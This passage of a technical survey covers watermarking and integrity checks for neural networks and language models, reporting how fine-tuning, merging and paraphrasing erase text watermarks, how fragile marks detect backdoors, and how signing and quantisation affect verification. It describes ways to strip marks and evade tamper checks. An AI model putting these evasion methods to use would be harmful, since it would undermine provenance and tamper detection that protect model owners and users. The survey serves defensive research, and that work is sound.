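| Half the weights pruned (three methods) | 98–100% | 8.0–8.8 | 91–97% | 10.5–10.8 |
| Even merge with the unmarked model | 50% | 7.7 | 68% | 12.0 |
| Web text, full fine-tuning, 500 steps | 35% | 5.7 | 48% | 7.7 |
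| Web text, full fine-tuning, 2,500 steps | 22% | 5.5 | 29% | 7.1 |
| Mathematics, full fine-tuning, 500 steps | 75% | 4.9 | 69% | 6.4 |
| Mathematics, full fine-tuning, 2,500 steps | 55% | 4.6 | 66% | 5.8 |
| Mathematics, LoRA, 2,500 steps | 99% | 6.5 | 96% | 7.2 |

With 100 continuations, a TPR near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 points. GaussMark's lead after an even merge is probably real, but the gap between 22% and 29% could easily be due to chance. The drops after merging and after fine-tuning on web text are much too large to be due to chance.

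Both marks survived quantisation and pruning. The pruning methods and several of the quantisation methods tested set the new weights to keep the model's behaviour, including the mark, close to the original.

LoRA weakened the watermarks less than full fine-tuning did. On web text, the distilled watermark had a TPR of 76% after 500 steps of LoRA and 52% after 2,500, compared with 35% and 22% for full fine-tuning. LoRA fine-tuning on mathematics problems hardly affected either watermark in news articles.

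The perplexities measure how predictable the continuations are to another model, Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, and Gloaguen and colleagues give no figure for unmarked Llama 2. We therefore cannot tell from them how much the marks degrade the model. After a merge that was 90% unmarked model, perplexity was 7.1 for the red-green version and 10.0 for GaussMark, although these two models should be almost identical. Differences of two or three points in this table may therefore have nothing to do with the marks.

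Gloaguen and colleagues tested two other existing schemes. The first distils a different sampler mark, and its TPR was only 81% before any change. The second adds a layer that gives each token a fixed random bonus. It kept a TPR of 93% after an even merge but offers little protection, because models like Llama 2 do not normally have such a layer and a user can delete it.

### Merging dilutes the signal

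The tests merged the two models with SLERP, which interpolates between them along an arc instead of a straight line. For models this similar, the result is nearly a plain weighted average. An even merge therefore halves GaussMark's random shift, and should also halve the average Z.

This rule predicts the results well. If Z is normally distributed across texts with a standard deviation of 1, a TPR of 99% at a threshold of 1.645 implies an average Z of about 3.97. Halving that average to 1.99 would leave 63% of texts above the threshold.

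| Share of the unmarked model | GaussMark: predicted TPR | GaussMark: measured | Distilled red-green: measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97% | 97% | 98% |
| 30% | 87% | 82% | 82% |
| 50% | 63% | 68% | 50% |
| 70% | 32% | 33% | 17% |
| 90% | 11% | 10% | 4% |

The distilled watermark faded faster once the unmarked model made up at least half of the merge. One likely reason is that the bias toward green tokens depends on small changes in many layers acting together, so weakening them all at once reduces the bias more than proportionally.

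Merging a watermarked model with its unmarked original is a harsh test. Gloaguen and colleagues point out that people normally merge models from the same family, and if the published ancestor has a watermark, all its descendants start with it. An owner can prevent this exact merge by never publishing the unmarked weights.

### Why fine-tuning erases a text mark

The Uchida mark often survives fine-tuning because training moves the weights in directions unrelated to the secret key. A distilled text mark lacks this protection, because a user who fine-tunes the model on ordinary web text unknowingly trains it to drop the mark. Only about a quarter of the tokens in that text are green, and the training objective penalises the model for giving green tokens a higher probability than that. In these tests, 500 steps covered only about 8 million tokens.

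An experiment by Xue, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *OpenMarkX*, supports this explanation. They fine-tuned a watermarked Llama 3 model on three kinds of text. Watermarked text preserved the mark, ordinary text made it undetectable, and text with the preference reversed, with mostly red tokens, greatly weakened it. The weights changed in all three cases, so the difference came from the content of the training text.

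It also explains why the table shows less harm from training on mathematics. The model learned to write unmarked mathematics, but the test used news articles. When Gloaguen and colleagues tested answers to mathematics questions after the same kind of fine-tuning, none of the marks was durable. This second test is more realistic, because a user who fine-tunes a model on mathematics will mostly use it for mathematics.

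Distillation, by contrast, erases the Uchida mark but can pass on a text mark, because the copy learns from marked outputs.

### Longer distillation

Gloaguen and colleagues tried to embed the mark more firmly by training for longer. They distilled the red-green mark into GPT-2, a much smaller model, using about 9 billion tokens instead of the usual 40 million. This time they tested 1,000 continuations per model.

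After 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on web text, the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate was 63% for the model with longer training and 47% for the one with standard training. After the same number of steps on mathematics, the rates were 81% and 48% respectively. A third model, trained from random weights to learn from the watermarked teacher, had the highest rate after fine-tuning on mathematics, at 91%, but only 57% after fine-tuning on web text. Its training before fine-tuning included no unmarked text, and Gloaguen and colleagues suggest that this helped it keep the watermark on text outside the fine-tuning subject.

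A version trained on about 1.4 billion tokens was slightly more durable than versions trained for longer. These results may not apply to larger models. The standard mark lasted much better in GPT-2, which is smaller than Llama 2. After 2,500 training steps on web text, the true positive rate at a 5% false positive rate was 73% in GPT-2 and 22% in Llama 2.

They also tried confining the mark to weights that had changed little when fine-tuning erased an earlier version of it. In Llama 2, the TPR after an even merge was 59%, up from 50%, but the difference is within the margin of error. The change made no difference after 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on web text.

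### MarkTune: a stronger signal at lower cost

A watermark that starts with a stronger signal can lose more of it before becoming undetectable. In GaussMark, a larger random shift strengthens the signal but makes the text worse. MarkTune instead starts with a small shift and strengthens its effect through reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from scores on its outputs.

The model writes passages, and the owner computes GaussMark's Z for each one. Training then makes passages with a high Z more likely, while a penalty protects quality. The objective to maximise is:

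J = average Z of the model's passages − λ × quality penalty

The penalty is the model's prediction error on human-written text, or its distance from a stronger model of the same family. Zhao and colleagues chose these over the usual penalty for moving away from the original model. A detectable mark requires that movement, so the usual penalty would work against the reward. When they tried the usual penalty, the result was no better than plain GaussMark at the same text quality.

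Each model was tested on 500 prompts from news articles, with 200-token answers. The tests included the unmarked models, so these figures show how much the watermarks reduce performance. SynthID is Google's sampling-based watermark. The true positive rate (TPR) is measured at a 1% false positive rate (FPR).

| Mark | Llama 2 7B: TPR | Perplexity | Qwen3 4B: TPR | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
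| None | – | 6.55 | – | 4.92 |
| Distilled red-green | 58.2% | 7.04 | 76.2% | 5.54 |
| GaussMark | 71.2% | 6.78 | 78.8% | 5.16 |
| MarkTune | 98.2% | 6.75 | 96.4% | 5.04 |
| SynthID, in the sampler | 99.4% | 6.73 | 98.6% | 5.05 |

MarkTune raised perplexity by 3% on Llama 2 and 2% on Qwen3, and was nearly as detectable as a watermark applied by the sampler. On a set of long-answer questions, MarkTune had a true positive rate of 93.0% on Llama 2 and raised perplexity by 4%. The watermarks in this comparison are weaker than those of Gloaguen and colleagues because Zhao and colleagues tuned each method to do little damage to the text.

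MarkTune's stronger signal also survives paraphrasing better. After a program paraphrased Llama 2's text, the TPR was 83.6% with MarkTune and 24.0% with GaussMark. MarkTune's TPR fell to 27.0% with a more aggressive paraphrase and to 8.0% when half the words were deleted.

When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned the marked models on web text with LoRA, MarkTune faded about as fast as the other marks. It was still clearly detectable after 1,500 steps only because it had been more detectable at the start. This is an improvement for users' lighter adaptations, but LoRA was also the gentler kind of fine-tuning in Gloaguen and colleagues' results. The mark also passed through distillation, where a new, unmarked model of the same design acquired most of the marked model's detectability by training on its probabilities.

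### OpenMark: a rule that the model can learn

Xue and colleagues saw a different weakness in the distilled mark: the student never fully learns the red-green rule. In one test, the student used noticeably fewer green tokens than its teacher. The chance that a marked text scores higher than an unmarked one was 99% for the teacher and 84% for the student.

Their method, OpenMark, therefore lets the rule change during training. A small network with 1.16 million weights takes the previous ten words as input and gives every possible next token a bonus between −1 and 1. The teacher is the original model with these bonuses added. The student and the small network train together to reduce the KL divergence between teacher and student, so the rule shifts towards patterns the student can learn easily. The owner checks a text by averaging the bonuses of its tokens.

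Without further constraints, training the two networks would produce no mark, since bonuses of zero are the easiest to learn. Xue and colleagues add terms that keep the bonuses away from zero, balance positive and negative ones, and stop the network from always favouring the same tokens.

OpenMark also prepares the student for fine-tuning. At each step, the developer measures L_anti, the student's error on text with the reversed preference, and its gradient g. A step in the direction −g would teach the student the reversed preference and so erase the mark. The developer adds this penalty to the objective:

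β [ L_anti(θ) − L_anti(θ − α·g/‖g‖) ]

Here θ is the student's weights, α is the length of the step and β sets the strength of the penalty. The bracketed term is how much the erasing step would reduce the error on reversed text. Training keeps this term small so that a step in this direction has little effect on the watermark.

The next table shows the TPR at 5% FPR for Llama 3 with 8 billion weights.

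| Change | Distilled red-green | OpenMark |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 99% |
| 4-bit weights (two methods) | 91–95% | 94–98% |
| Even merge with the unmarked model | 30% | 57% |
| Mathematics, 300 steps | 48% | 70% |
| Mathematics, 1,500 steps | 23% | 37% |
| Code, 1,500 steps | 26% | 39% |

Perplexity was 4.2 with OpenMark and 4.9 with the distilled red-green mark, compared with 3.6 for the unmarked model. Accuracy on four question sets fell by at most 0.43 points. Xue and colleagues confirmed that OpenMark's learned rule contributes by replacing it with a fixed one, which lowered the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate from 92% to 86% and raised perplexity to 4.6.

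The mark is still not durable. At a 1% false positive rate, the true positive rate was 28% after the even merge and 17% after 1,500 steps of fine-tuning on either mathematics or code. The test texts were continuations of general web pages, so the fine-tuning data covered a different subject. The table omits fine-tuning on general web text, which did the most damage to the earlier marks.

### Training through the merge

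Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026), in *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, prepare a model for merging by merging it throughout training. They call this merge-adversarial training. It starts with a trainable copy θ of the original weights θ_0 and repeats five steps:

1. Take a passage of text and compute the original model's probabilities, with the red-green bonus added to the likeliest 100 tokens at each position.
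2. Draw a random share α between 0.1 and 1.
3. Form a temporary merged model, θ_M = αθ + (1 − α)θ_0.
4. Measure the KL divergence between the marked probabilities and those of the merged model.
5. Adjust θ to reduce this divergence, leaving θ_0 unchanged.

If training has shifted the weights by Δ, the merged model has the weights θ_0 + αΔ. Ordinary distillation only requires the mark to appear at α = 1, but with this method the marked probabilities should be the same for every α from 0.1 to 1. The mark therefore has to reach full strength by α = 0.1 and stay level as α increases, whereas GaussMark's signal shrinks in proportion to α.

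Scharff and colleagues watermarked an instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion weights. Across their SLERP merges, the new training raised the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate by an average of 25 percentage points over ordinary distillation, and by up to 51. Before any merging, the rate on English text was 98.0% with the new training and 98.7% with ordinary distillation, so a stronger initial watermark does not explain the gain.

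Their most realistic test imitates a user who fine-tunes the marked model separately on German and on mathematics and then merges the two evenly.

| Language or subject of the test text | Ordinary distillation: better of the two fine-tuned models | After merging them | Merge-adversarial: better of the two | After merging them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 35.4% | 34.8% | 36.1% | 47.0% |
| German | 41.4% | 21.6% | 39.8% | 70.4% |
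| Mathematics | 25.0% | 8.3% | 28.5% | 53.0% |

With merge-adversarial training, the merged model carries a clearer mark than either of its parents. This is possible because both parents were fine-tuned from the same marked model, θ. Averaging θ + a and θ + b gives θ + (a + b)/2, which keeps all of θ and halves the fine-tuning changes a and b. A mark that tolerates dilution can then partly recover, but the mark did not recover in a model trained with ordinary distillation.

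Merge-adversarial training also helped two other distilled watermarks survive merging. An even merge with the unmarked model reduced their TPR from almost 90% to 7% and 2%, but with the training it stayed at about 88% and 87%. The gain was smaller in a Qwen model with 3 billion weights, where the training raised the TPR after an even merge from 27% to 45%. Scharff and colleagues tested GaussMark without the new training, and its TPR fell from 89% to 34%, compared with the 29% predicted by the halving rule.

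They say the method does not reduce model performance before merging, which is true only in comparison with ordinary distillation. Compared with the unmarked model, perplexity on English text rose from 3.81 to 5.69 (49%). Accuracy fell from 85.0% to 81.9% on school mathematics problems and from 68.8% to 67.6% on a broad test of knowledge. Most of the rise in perplexity comes from the size of the red-green bonus, since the same bonus in a sampler gave 5.65. MarkTune degrades the model much less, which suggests that a different mark could avoid the loss, but nobody has yet combined the two methods. Scharff and colleagues expect the combination to be harder, because training would have to work through GaussMark's detector.

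### The mark fades where people use the model

Merge-adversarial training does little to protect the watermark from fine-tuning itself. Scharff and colleagues fine-tuned the watermarked model on three subjects and tested each version before any merging. These are the true positive rates at a 1% false positive rate for the models with merge-adversarial training.

| Model | English text | German text | Mathematics |
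|---|---|---|---|
| Marked model | 98.0% | 99.0% | 96.4% |
| Fine-tuned on German | 33.8% | 17.1% | 28.5% |
| Fine-tuned on mathematics | 36.1% | 39.8% | 24.4% |
| Fine-tuned on French | 51.4% | 53.8% | 27.0% |

On text in the subject used for fine-tuning, the true positive rate (TPR) fell from about 98% to between 15% and 25%. Models with ordinary distillation lost about as much. The mark also weakened in other subjects, but the drop was largest in German for the German model and in mathematics for the mathematics model, which are the kinds of text their users want. A test on general English would have made the German model's mark look twice as durable as it is in practice.

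The EU rules are meant to make individual texts recognisable as AI-generated, and a detector that misses five out of six German answers is of little use for that. It is more useful to an owner who wants to know which model a service runs, because the owner can collect many texts from the service. Out of 100 German answers from the fine-tuned model, the detector would flag about 17. Out of 100 from an unrelated model, it would flag about one, and it would flag ten or more in only one of 13 million such samples.

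That figure assumes that false alarms are independent and that the FPR is 1%. Answers on similar topics repeat phrases, and the same key scores them all, so one phrase that happens to score high could cause many false alarms. The FPR can also differ slightly from its target. Xue and colleagues set their threshold for 1% on human text, and it flagged 1.28% of the texts from the unmarked version of the same model. An owner should therefore run the same questions through several unmarked models before relying on such a count.

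## Watermarks designed to break when a model is altered

A fragile watermark should fail as soon as anyone changes the model without permission. The change users fear most is a backdoor. For example, an attacker can fine-tune a traffic-sign classifier to read a stop sign with a sticker on it as a speed limit sign, while still classifying other signs correctly. Accuracy tests can easily miss such a backdoor. Le Merrer and Trédan (2019) note in *TamperNN* that one face-recognition network lost only 2.35% of its accuracy on average when researchers gave it a backdoor.

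Some fragile marks sit in the weights. Others consist of secret inputs whose answers change when the weights do.

### DeepiSign: a check in the fine detail of the weights

*DeepiSign* (Abuadbba, Kim and Nepal, 2021) hides a short text and its hash in every layer. To disturb the network as little as possible, it first applies a wavelet transform, which separates the broad pattern in a row of numbers from the fine detail. The simplest wavelet transform replaces two neighbouring weights with their average and half their difference. Weights of 0.30 and 0.26 become 0.28 and 0.02, whose sum and difference are the original weights.

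The developer writes the mark into the detail, which is half the difference between two weights. For weights of 0.30 and 0.26, this is 0.02. The developer adds 1 to make the number positive, multiplies it by 10,000 and replaces the last two binary digits of the result with two bits of the message. Here the result is 10,200, which ends in 00 in binary. Replacing those digits with 11 gives 10,203, so the half-difference becomes 0.0203 and the weights become 0.3003 and 0.2597. The actual method uses a more elaborate wavelet, sorts each layer into 32 bands and writes only in the 16 finest. A secret list of 256 numbers determines where each bit goes. A customer who has the list can extract the text and the hash on their own computer and check whether they still match.

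ResNet-18's accuracy on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet was unchanged to two decimal places with two hidden bits per coefficient, and fell by 0.02 to 0.08 points with three or four. The check detected every attack in all four networks tested. Inserting a backdoor corrupted 46% to 63% of the hidden bits, and fine-tuning corrupted 54% to 71%.

Abuadbba and colleagues did not look for the smallest change the check detects. The scaled numbers keep four decimal places, so changes well below 0.0001 could leave every bit intact. A larger gap is that the hash covers the hidden text, not the weights. In the example, adding 0.05 to both weights changes their average but not their half-difference, so the hidden bits stay the same. An attacker who changed only the broad bands might therefore pass the check.

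### Marks that the recipient can undo

In *Reversible Watermarking in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Integrity Authentication*, Guan, Feng and colleagues (2021) avoid this gap by hashing the whole model. Hiding the hash in the weights changes them, so the hash would no longer match. They therefore use a mark that can be removed exactly. The recipient extracts the hash, restores the original weights, hashes them and compares the two hashes.

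The method treats two digits of each chosen weight as a whole number. For a weight of 0.03472, the second and third significant digits give 47. Suppose 47 is the most common number in the layer. The developer adds one to every number between 47 and the next unused value, which leaves 48 free. The developer then keeps a 47 unchanged to encode a 0 or changes it to 48 to encode a 1, which turns 0.03472 into 0.03482. To undo this, the recipient reads each 48 as a 1, changes it back to 47 and subtracts one from the numbers that were raised earlier.

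Guan and colleagues measured top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, the share of images for which the right class is among the network's five best guesses. Across five networks, the mark changed accuracy by between a gain of 0.2 points and a loss of 0.6. The largest loss came from embedding a message of 70,416 bits, whereas a hash is only 256 bits long. Removing the mark restored all five networks exactly. In principle the check detects a change to a single weight, and it detected every alteration the researchers tried.

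An attacker who can write the mark can defeat a hash-based watermark by removing the old mark, altering the weights and embedding a new hash. The security argument for these watermarks relies on the difficulty of finding two models with the same hash, but this attack does not require two such models. Encryption prevents it only if the attacker lacks the key, and everyone who checks the model needs that key.

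Qin, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Reversible Quantization Index Modulation for Static Deep Neural Network Watermarking*, found that only about 1% of weights could carry a bit in Guan and colleagues' scheme, because the digit pairs are spread almost evenly over the possible values. Their own method can use every weight. It places two sets of evenly spaced points along the number line, one for each value of a bit, and moves the weight most of the way to the nearest point in the right set:

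marked weight = α·Q + (1 − α)·s

Here s is the original weight, Q is the chosen point and α is a secret number between 0.5 and 1. Take a weight of 0.130, with α = 0.8 and points 0.1 apart in each set. The points for 0 include 0.075 and 0.175, and those for 1 include 0.025, 0.125 and 0.225. To write a 0, the developer picks 0.175, the nearer of the first two:

0.8 × 0.175 + 0.2 × 0.130 = 0.166

To read the bit, the owner finds the point from either set that is nearest to 0.166. This is 0.175, so the bit is 0. The part of the original weight that remains in the marked one then allows exact restoration:

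(0.166 − 0.8 × 0.175) / 0.2 = 0.130

Tampering shows up in the restored value. If someone changes 0.166 to 0.167, the bit still reads correctly, but the restored weight is 0.135 instead of 0.13, because the formula multiplies the 0.001 error by 1/(1 − α), which is five here. Qin and colleagues used α = 0.8675 in their tests, which multiplies errors by about 7.5, including the computer's rounding errors.

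The owner or a trusted third party checks for tampering by comparing the restored weights with the originals. Someone who has the originals could mark them again and compare the result directly with the suspect file, so the mark does little to help detect tampering. The mark also reduces accuracy sharply until the weights are restored. Qin and colleagues suggest that a seller could publish the damaged version as a free trial and give paying customers the key to restore it.

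### Weights that check and repair each other

*Adaptive White-Box Watermarking with Self-Mutual Check Parameters in Deep Neural Networks* (Gao, Yin and colleagues, 2023) describes a scheme that uses most of each weight's fraction bits to find and repair damage. A standard 32-bit weight has one sign bit, eight exponent bits and 23 fraction bits. The scheme keeps the first 11 bits and reuses the other 21.

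| Bits | Use |
|---|---|
| 1–11 | Sign, scale and the first two binary digits |
| 12 | Correction for lost accuracy |
| 13–23 | Check on this weight and the previous one |
| 24–32 | Check on the first 23 bits of this weight |

(The paper gives the neighbour check eight bits, but the total comes to 32 only with 11.)

A secret key shuffles the layer's weights into a ring, so each has a neighbour on either side. The neighbour check combines the leading bits of two weights and the key using XOR, which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. Suppose two neighbouring weights begin with 1011 and 0110 and the key is 0101. The second weight stores 1000. If the first weight is damaged, combining 1000, 0110 and 0101 with XOR recovers 1011.

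Overwriting so many digits can change a weight of 0.30 to anything between 0.25 and 0.3125. This reduced ResNet-50's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 73.93% to 58.27%. Gao and colleagues then used the gradient to choose the value of bit 12 in some weights, and accuracy rose to 74.01%. They kept only the settings that improved accuracy on the test images, so this figure is probably too high.

The paper puts the chance of missing a change to one weight at about one in a million. But the self-check as printed leaves bit 12 unprotected, so an attacker could undo the accuracy correction without failing either check. This is because it stores the remainder after dividing the first 23 bits by 512, which is just the last nine of those bits. The paper allows another hash function in place of the remainder, and the scheme needs one to detect every possible single-bit change.

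Anyone with the weights and the key can run the check. To test repair, the researchers replaced weights in the first layer with random values. The three larger networks recovered their performance as long as less than 20% of the weights had changed. At 20%, about one damaged weight in five also has a damaged neighbour, which makes repair impossible. The scheme also needs 32-bit weights, because a 16-bit weight has no room for 20 check bits.

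### Inputs on the edge between two classes

A black-box check uses inputs about which the classifier is almost undecided. If the scores for the two likeliest classes are 2.001 and 2.000, a tiny change to the weights can reverse their order. When the weights w change by a small amount Δw, a score f changes by approximately:

Δf ≈ (∂f/∂w) · Δw

An input is therefore more sensitive when the gap between the scores is smaller or when the scores depend more strongly on the weights.

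Yin, Yin and Zhang (2022), in *Neural Network Fragile Watermarking with No Model Performance Degradation*, train a second network to generate such inputs and leave the classifier untouched. The objective for the second network is:

L = L_cla + a·Var(p)

L_cla penalises inputs that do not get their secret labels. Var(p) is the variance of the classifier's probabilities across the classes, which is small when many classes are nearly tied. The weight *a* sets how much this variance counts. For one of these triggers, five classes had probabilities between 14.6% and 14.9% and a sixth had 24.5%.

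The method tested by Yin and colleagues does not reduce accuracy. It is strictly a fingerprint, although the literature calls it a watermark. The user sends 100 triggers and treats a single changed label as tampering. When only the last layer was fine-tuned and the parameter *a* was 100 or more, four ResNet classifiers gave on average between 23% and 56% of the expected labels. When *a* was 1, no label changed, so the fine-tuning went undetected. On CIFAR-100, at least three of the 100 triggers changed in each of 60 passes. Yin and colleagues tested only fine-tuning.

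The best evidence on the smallest detectable change comes from Gao, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Fragile Model Watermark for integrity protection*. They create pairs of images that lie just on either side of a boundary between two classes. When they fine-tuned a ResNet-18 at a learning rate of one billionth, at least one label changed in 78% of the pairs, but no ordinary test image changed label. At a tenth of that rate, at least one label changed in 50% of the pairs. The method also detected the pruning of 0.1% of the weights. The method does not alter the model, but the service must return a score for every class because the user multiplies the scores by a secret matrix.

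This sensitivity could cause false alarms. Different processors can add the same numbers in a different order and get slightly different results, which might change the model's answer for an input so close to a boundary. Le Merrer and Trédan rule out false alarms by assuming that an unchanged model always gives the same answers. Gao and colleagues do not report testing their pairs on different hardware.

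*DeepAuth* (Lao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) does alter the model, to give each customer's copy its own signature. It retrains the network slightly until ten inputs near the decision boundary change label, and a trusted server later checks those inputs through the model's query interface. Accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points on MNIST and CIFAR-10, although up to 2.4% of CIFAR-10 predictions changed. On ImageNet, accuracy fell by 0.92 to 1.57 points. When the server allowed no errors, every fine-tuned model failed the check, as did every backdoored CIFAR-10 model, but 2% of backdoored MNIST models passed.

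### TamperNN: every change counts as an attack

Le Merrer and Trédan define an attack as any change that the model's creator or operator did not make. Even a harmless ownership mark counts as an attack if someone else adds it. They tested 8-bit quantisation, compression by setting small weights to zero, fine-tuning on 300 images, the insertion of a Frontier Stitching watermark, and a backdoor.

The researchers compared ordinary test images with three kinds of secret input, which they call markers. The first kind is random black-and-white patterns. The second is test images whose labels change when the researchers add a little noise to all the model's weights, and the third is images altered to fall just across a class boundary. The user needs only the labels the model returns, and the method doesn't change the model.

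Fewer than 2% of the ordinary images changed label after any of the first four attacks on three handwritten-digit classifiers. The boundary images did best overall. In one network, 79% of them changed after compression and 86% after the insertion of a watermark. If each marker reacts with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of s markers reveals the change is:

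c = 1 − (1 − p)^s

The backdoor changed the labels of about 46% of the random patterns but only 5% of the ordinary images. If each label changes independently, a 99% chance of detection requires 8 random patterns or 86 ordinary images. In practice the labels may tend to change together, which would raise both numbers.

Some changes were too small for any of these inputs to reveal. When the researchers set all weights below 0.003 to zero in one network, accuracy stayed at 98.49% and they found no input whose label had changed. Raising the threshold to 0.004 changed accuracy by 0.02 percentage points, but the markers still did not reveal the alteration.

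### When a harmless change sets off the alarm

Quantisation to 8 bits raised the accuracy of one of these classifiers by 0.02 points and lowered that of the other two by at most 0.04. Most users would call this harmless, but with a fragile mark it sets off the same alarm as a backdoor. If the alarm goes off at every routine conversion, people will learn to ignore it. The owner can make new triggers for each approved version, but this works only if they know about every conversion.

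Another response is to raise the alarm only when more than a set number of triggers react. The results of Gao and colleagues show how difficult this can be. The table compares the share of their pairs that reacted with the share for an earlier method, which places triggers near a boundary without seeking out its most sensitive parts.

| Dataset | Earlier method: backdoor | Earlier method: 8-bit weights | Gao's pairs: backdoor | Gao's pairs: 8-bit weights |
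|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 86% | 55% | 99.6% | 45% |
| Traffic signs | 74% | 82% | 93% | 79% |
| Flowers | 48% | 64% | 99% | 49% |

With the earlier method, quantisation disturbed more triggers than the backdoor did on two of the three datasets, so no threshold could separate the two. With the newer pairs, a threshold of 85% would have worked in all three cases. It would still miss an attack that fine-tuned the model at very low learning rates, which also produced reactions below 85%.

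Semi-fragile marks build this tolerance into the triggers. According to *A survey of fragile model watermarking*, Yuan and colleagues introduced them in 2024 to ignore light pruning and quantisation but detect backdoors. They create each trigger X by minimising:

L(F(X), T) + α·‖S(X) − S(M)‖

The first term pushes the classifier's output F(X) towards a chosen class T. The second makes its scores for the trigger, S(X), resemble its scores for an ordinary image M of that class. Small changes to the model rarely affect its output for ordinary images, so a larger α should make the trigger more tolerant of them. According to the survey, it is hard to find a value of α that separates harmless changes from malicious ones in every situation. The size of a change is a poor indicator of its purpose, and an attacker who knows about the tolerance can try to stay within it.

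*Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines a robust signal with a fragile one in generated text, so that a detector can tell intact text from tampered and unmarked text.

### What a mark can do that a file hash cannot

A file hash detects any changed bit without reducing the model's accuracy. The clearest advantage of a fragile mark over a hash is that it can be checked remotely. A customer of an online service can't hash the model file but can still send triggers. This works only if the service answers them with the same model it uses for everyone else. A dishonest operator could keep a copy of the original and use it for any query that looks like a test. The survey describes PublicCheck, a 2023 method whose triggers look like natural images, which makes them harder to single out.

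A white-box mark has no such advantage, since anyone who can read the weights can also hash them. Abuadbba and colleagues argue that a separate signature can get lost and that a customer with many models would have to store many signatures. But DeepiSign still requires the customer to store a secret list and keep it safe. A hash of the model file also changes after edits that do not matter, such as an edit to a comment, but a developer can avoid this by hashing only the weights.

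Separate hashes for each layer would show which layer had changed, so the self-checking scheme's only advantage in locating damage is that it narrows the change down to individual weights. It can also repair the model, which a hash cannot do. A clean backup would repair the model more completely, so the scheme is most useful on a device that has neither a backup nor a connection to download one.

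The survey appeared as a preprint in 2024 and in a journal in January 2026. Two of its three authors helped design the self-checking weights and the paired triggers, so its assessment of them is not independent. The preprint counted nearly 20 significant works, most of them on image classifiers, and called for a common benchmark and for research on text, audio and video. *Trigger-Based Fragile Model Watermarking for Image Transformation Networks* (2024) extends triggers to networks that output images. The designs described above have been tested only on image classifiers, so their sensitivity in large language models is unknown.

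## Integrity checks kept outside the weights

"Integrity overlay" is a descriptive label, not an established term, for a tamper check added to a finished model without changing its weights. The simplest kind is a file hash, which works as well for a large language model as for a small image classifier because it depends only on the bytes in the file. Other kinds include signatures on model files, checksums that a device recomputes while the model runs, and proofs that fine-tuning changed a model only within a stated limit.

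### Signing the files

A hash protects users only if they get the right one. An attacker who replaces a model on a download site may also be able to replace the hash published beside it. A digital signature prevents this. The publisher creates it with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key.

In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, published a standard format for such signatures. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) describe it in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*. The signing program hashes every file in the model's folder, including the weights, settings and tokenizer. It lists the hashes in a manifest, signs the manifest and stores the signature in a separate file. To verify the model, a user checks the signature, hashes the files on disk and compares the results with the manifest.

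Signing only the weights leaves the rest of the release unprotected. Many language models come with a template that arranges the user's words into a prompt, and an attacker can alter the template without changing the weights. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes such an attack, which fails if the developer signs the whole release and the user verifies all of it before running the model.

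A successful check proves only that the files have not changed since the holder of a particular key or account signed them, not that the model is accurate, fair or free of backdoors. If an insider alters the weights before the company signs them, the signature will still verify. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), therefore recommends signing as early as possible and again at publication. *AI Integrity* (2026) points out that there is no stable hash to compare with during training because the weights keep changing.

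The check also depends on the signing system. Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048* describes a flaw the security company found in Sigstore, a system that lets people sign with an ordinary login instead of a long-lived key. Sigstore's certificates should expire after about ten minutes, but an attacker with one stolen login token could have forged valid signatures indefinitely. Sigstore's maintainers fixed the flaw on 22 November 2026, the day Chainguard reported it. One fix was for Sigstore's Python software, and the OpenSSF signing tool builds on the Python library, according to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*. People who verify models with Sigstore should therefore check that they have the updated version.

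NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. IBM signs its Granite language models, although its *Granite trust, safety and security* still calls signing an experimental feature. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped write the standard, reports that Google's model-sharing site Kaggle is adopting it too.

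Users may not check published signatures. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* explains that its software for running models automatically compares checksums of downloaded files, but users have to verify the signature themselves. To do so, they must find the exact model version, download the model, its signature and NVIDIA's certificate, and then run a command.

Customers of an online service have no model files to check. In a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, Sharif writes that no production system signs individual answers to tie them to a model version. The customers' remaining option is to query the model with secret inputs, like those used for black-box fragile marks. *Sensitive-Sample Fingerprinting of Deep Neural Networks* reports that such inputs detected over 99.95% of the attacks tested.

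### When people run a different file from the signed one

Many people run a 4-bit model quantised by someone other than its developer, and a signature on the original model does not cover the quantised version.

The person who quantised the model can sign the new file, but the signature shows only who made it. Someone who added a backdoor while quantising could sign the result too. To check that the file is a faithful conversion, a user has to repeat the quantisation from the original signed weights and get the same bytes.

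In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined 198 of the most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories in GGUF, a common file format for quantised models. None recorded everything needed to repeat the conversion, and all left out the build environment, meaning the compiler, processor type and settings for decimal arithmetic.

These details matter because a processor can round once or twice when it multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The rounding difference can change the step size the software chooses for a block of weights, and therefore the stored integers. Liu and Tsai tried to recreate files from four repositories that had disclosed their other inputs. Using only the published information, they reproduced none of the files in a popular 4-bit format. When they also supplied the rounding setting and, for some models, the precision used for each table of weights,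 they exactly recreated seven of eight target files on one common type of processor and five on another.

Liu and Tsai found that one compiler setting made the output identical on all the platforms they tested and raised perplexity by only 0.06%. The setting is not the default in llama.cpp, which many people use to make these files. A user could instead accept small differences between the two files, but those differences could mask tampering. In Liu and Tsai's tests, random edits to up to about 0.2% of the weights could pass as ordinary variation, and their statistical test also failed to detect a targeted edit.

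### Checksums while the model runs

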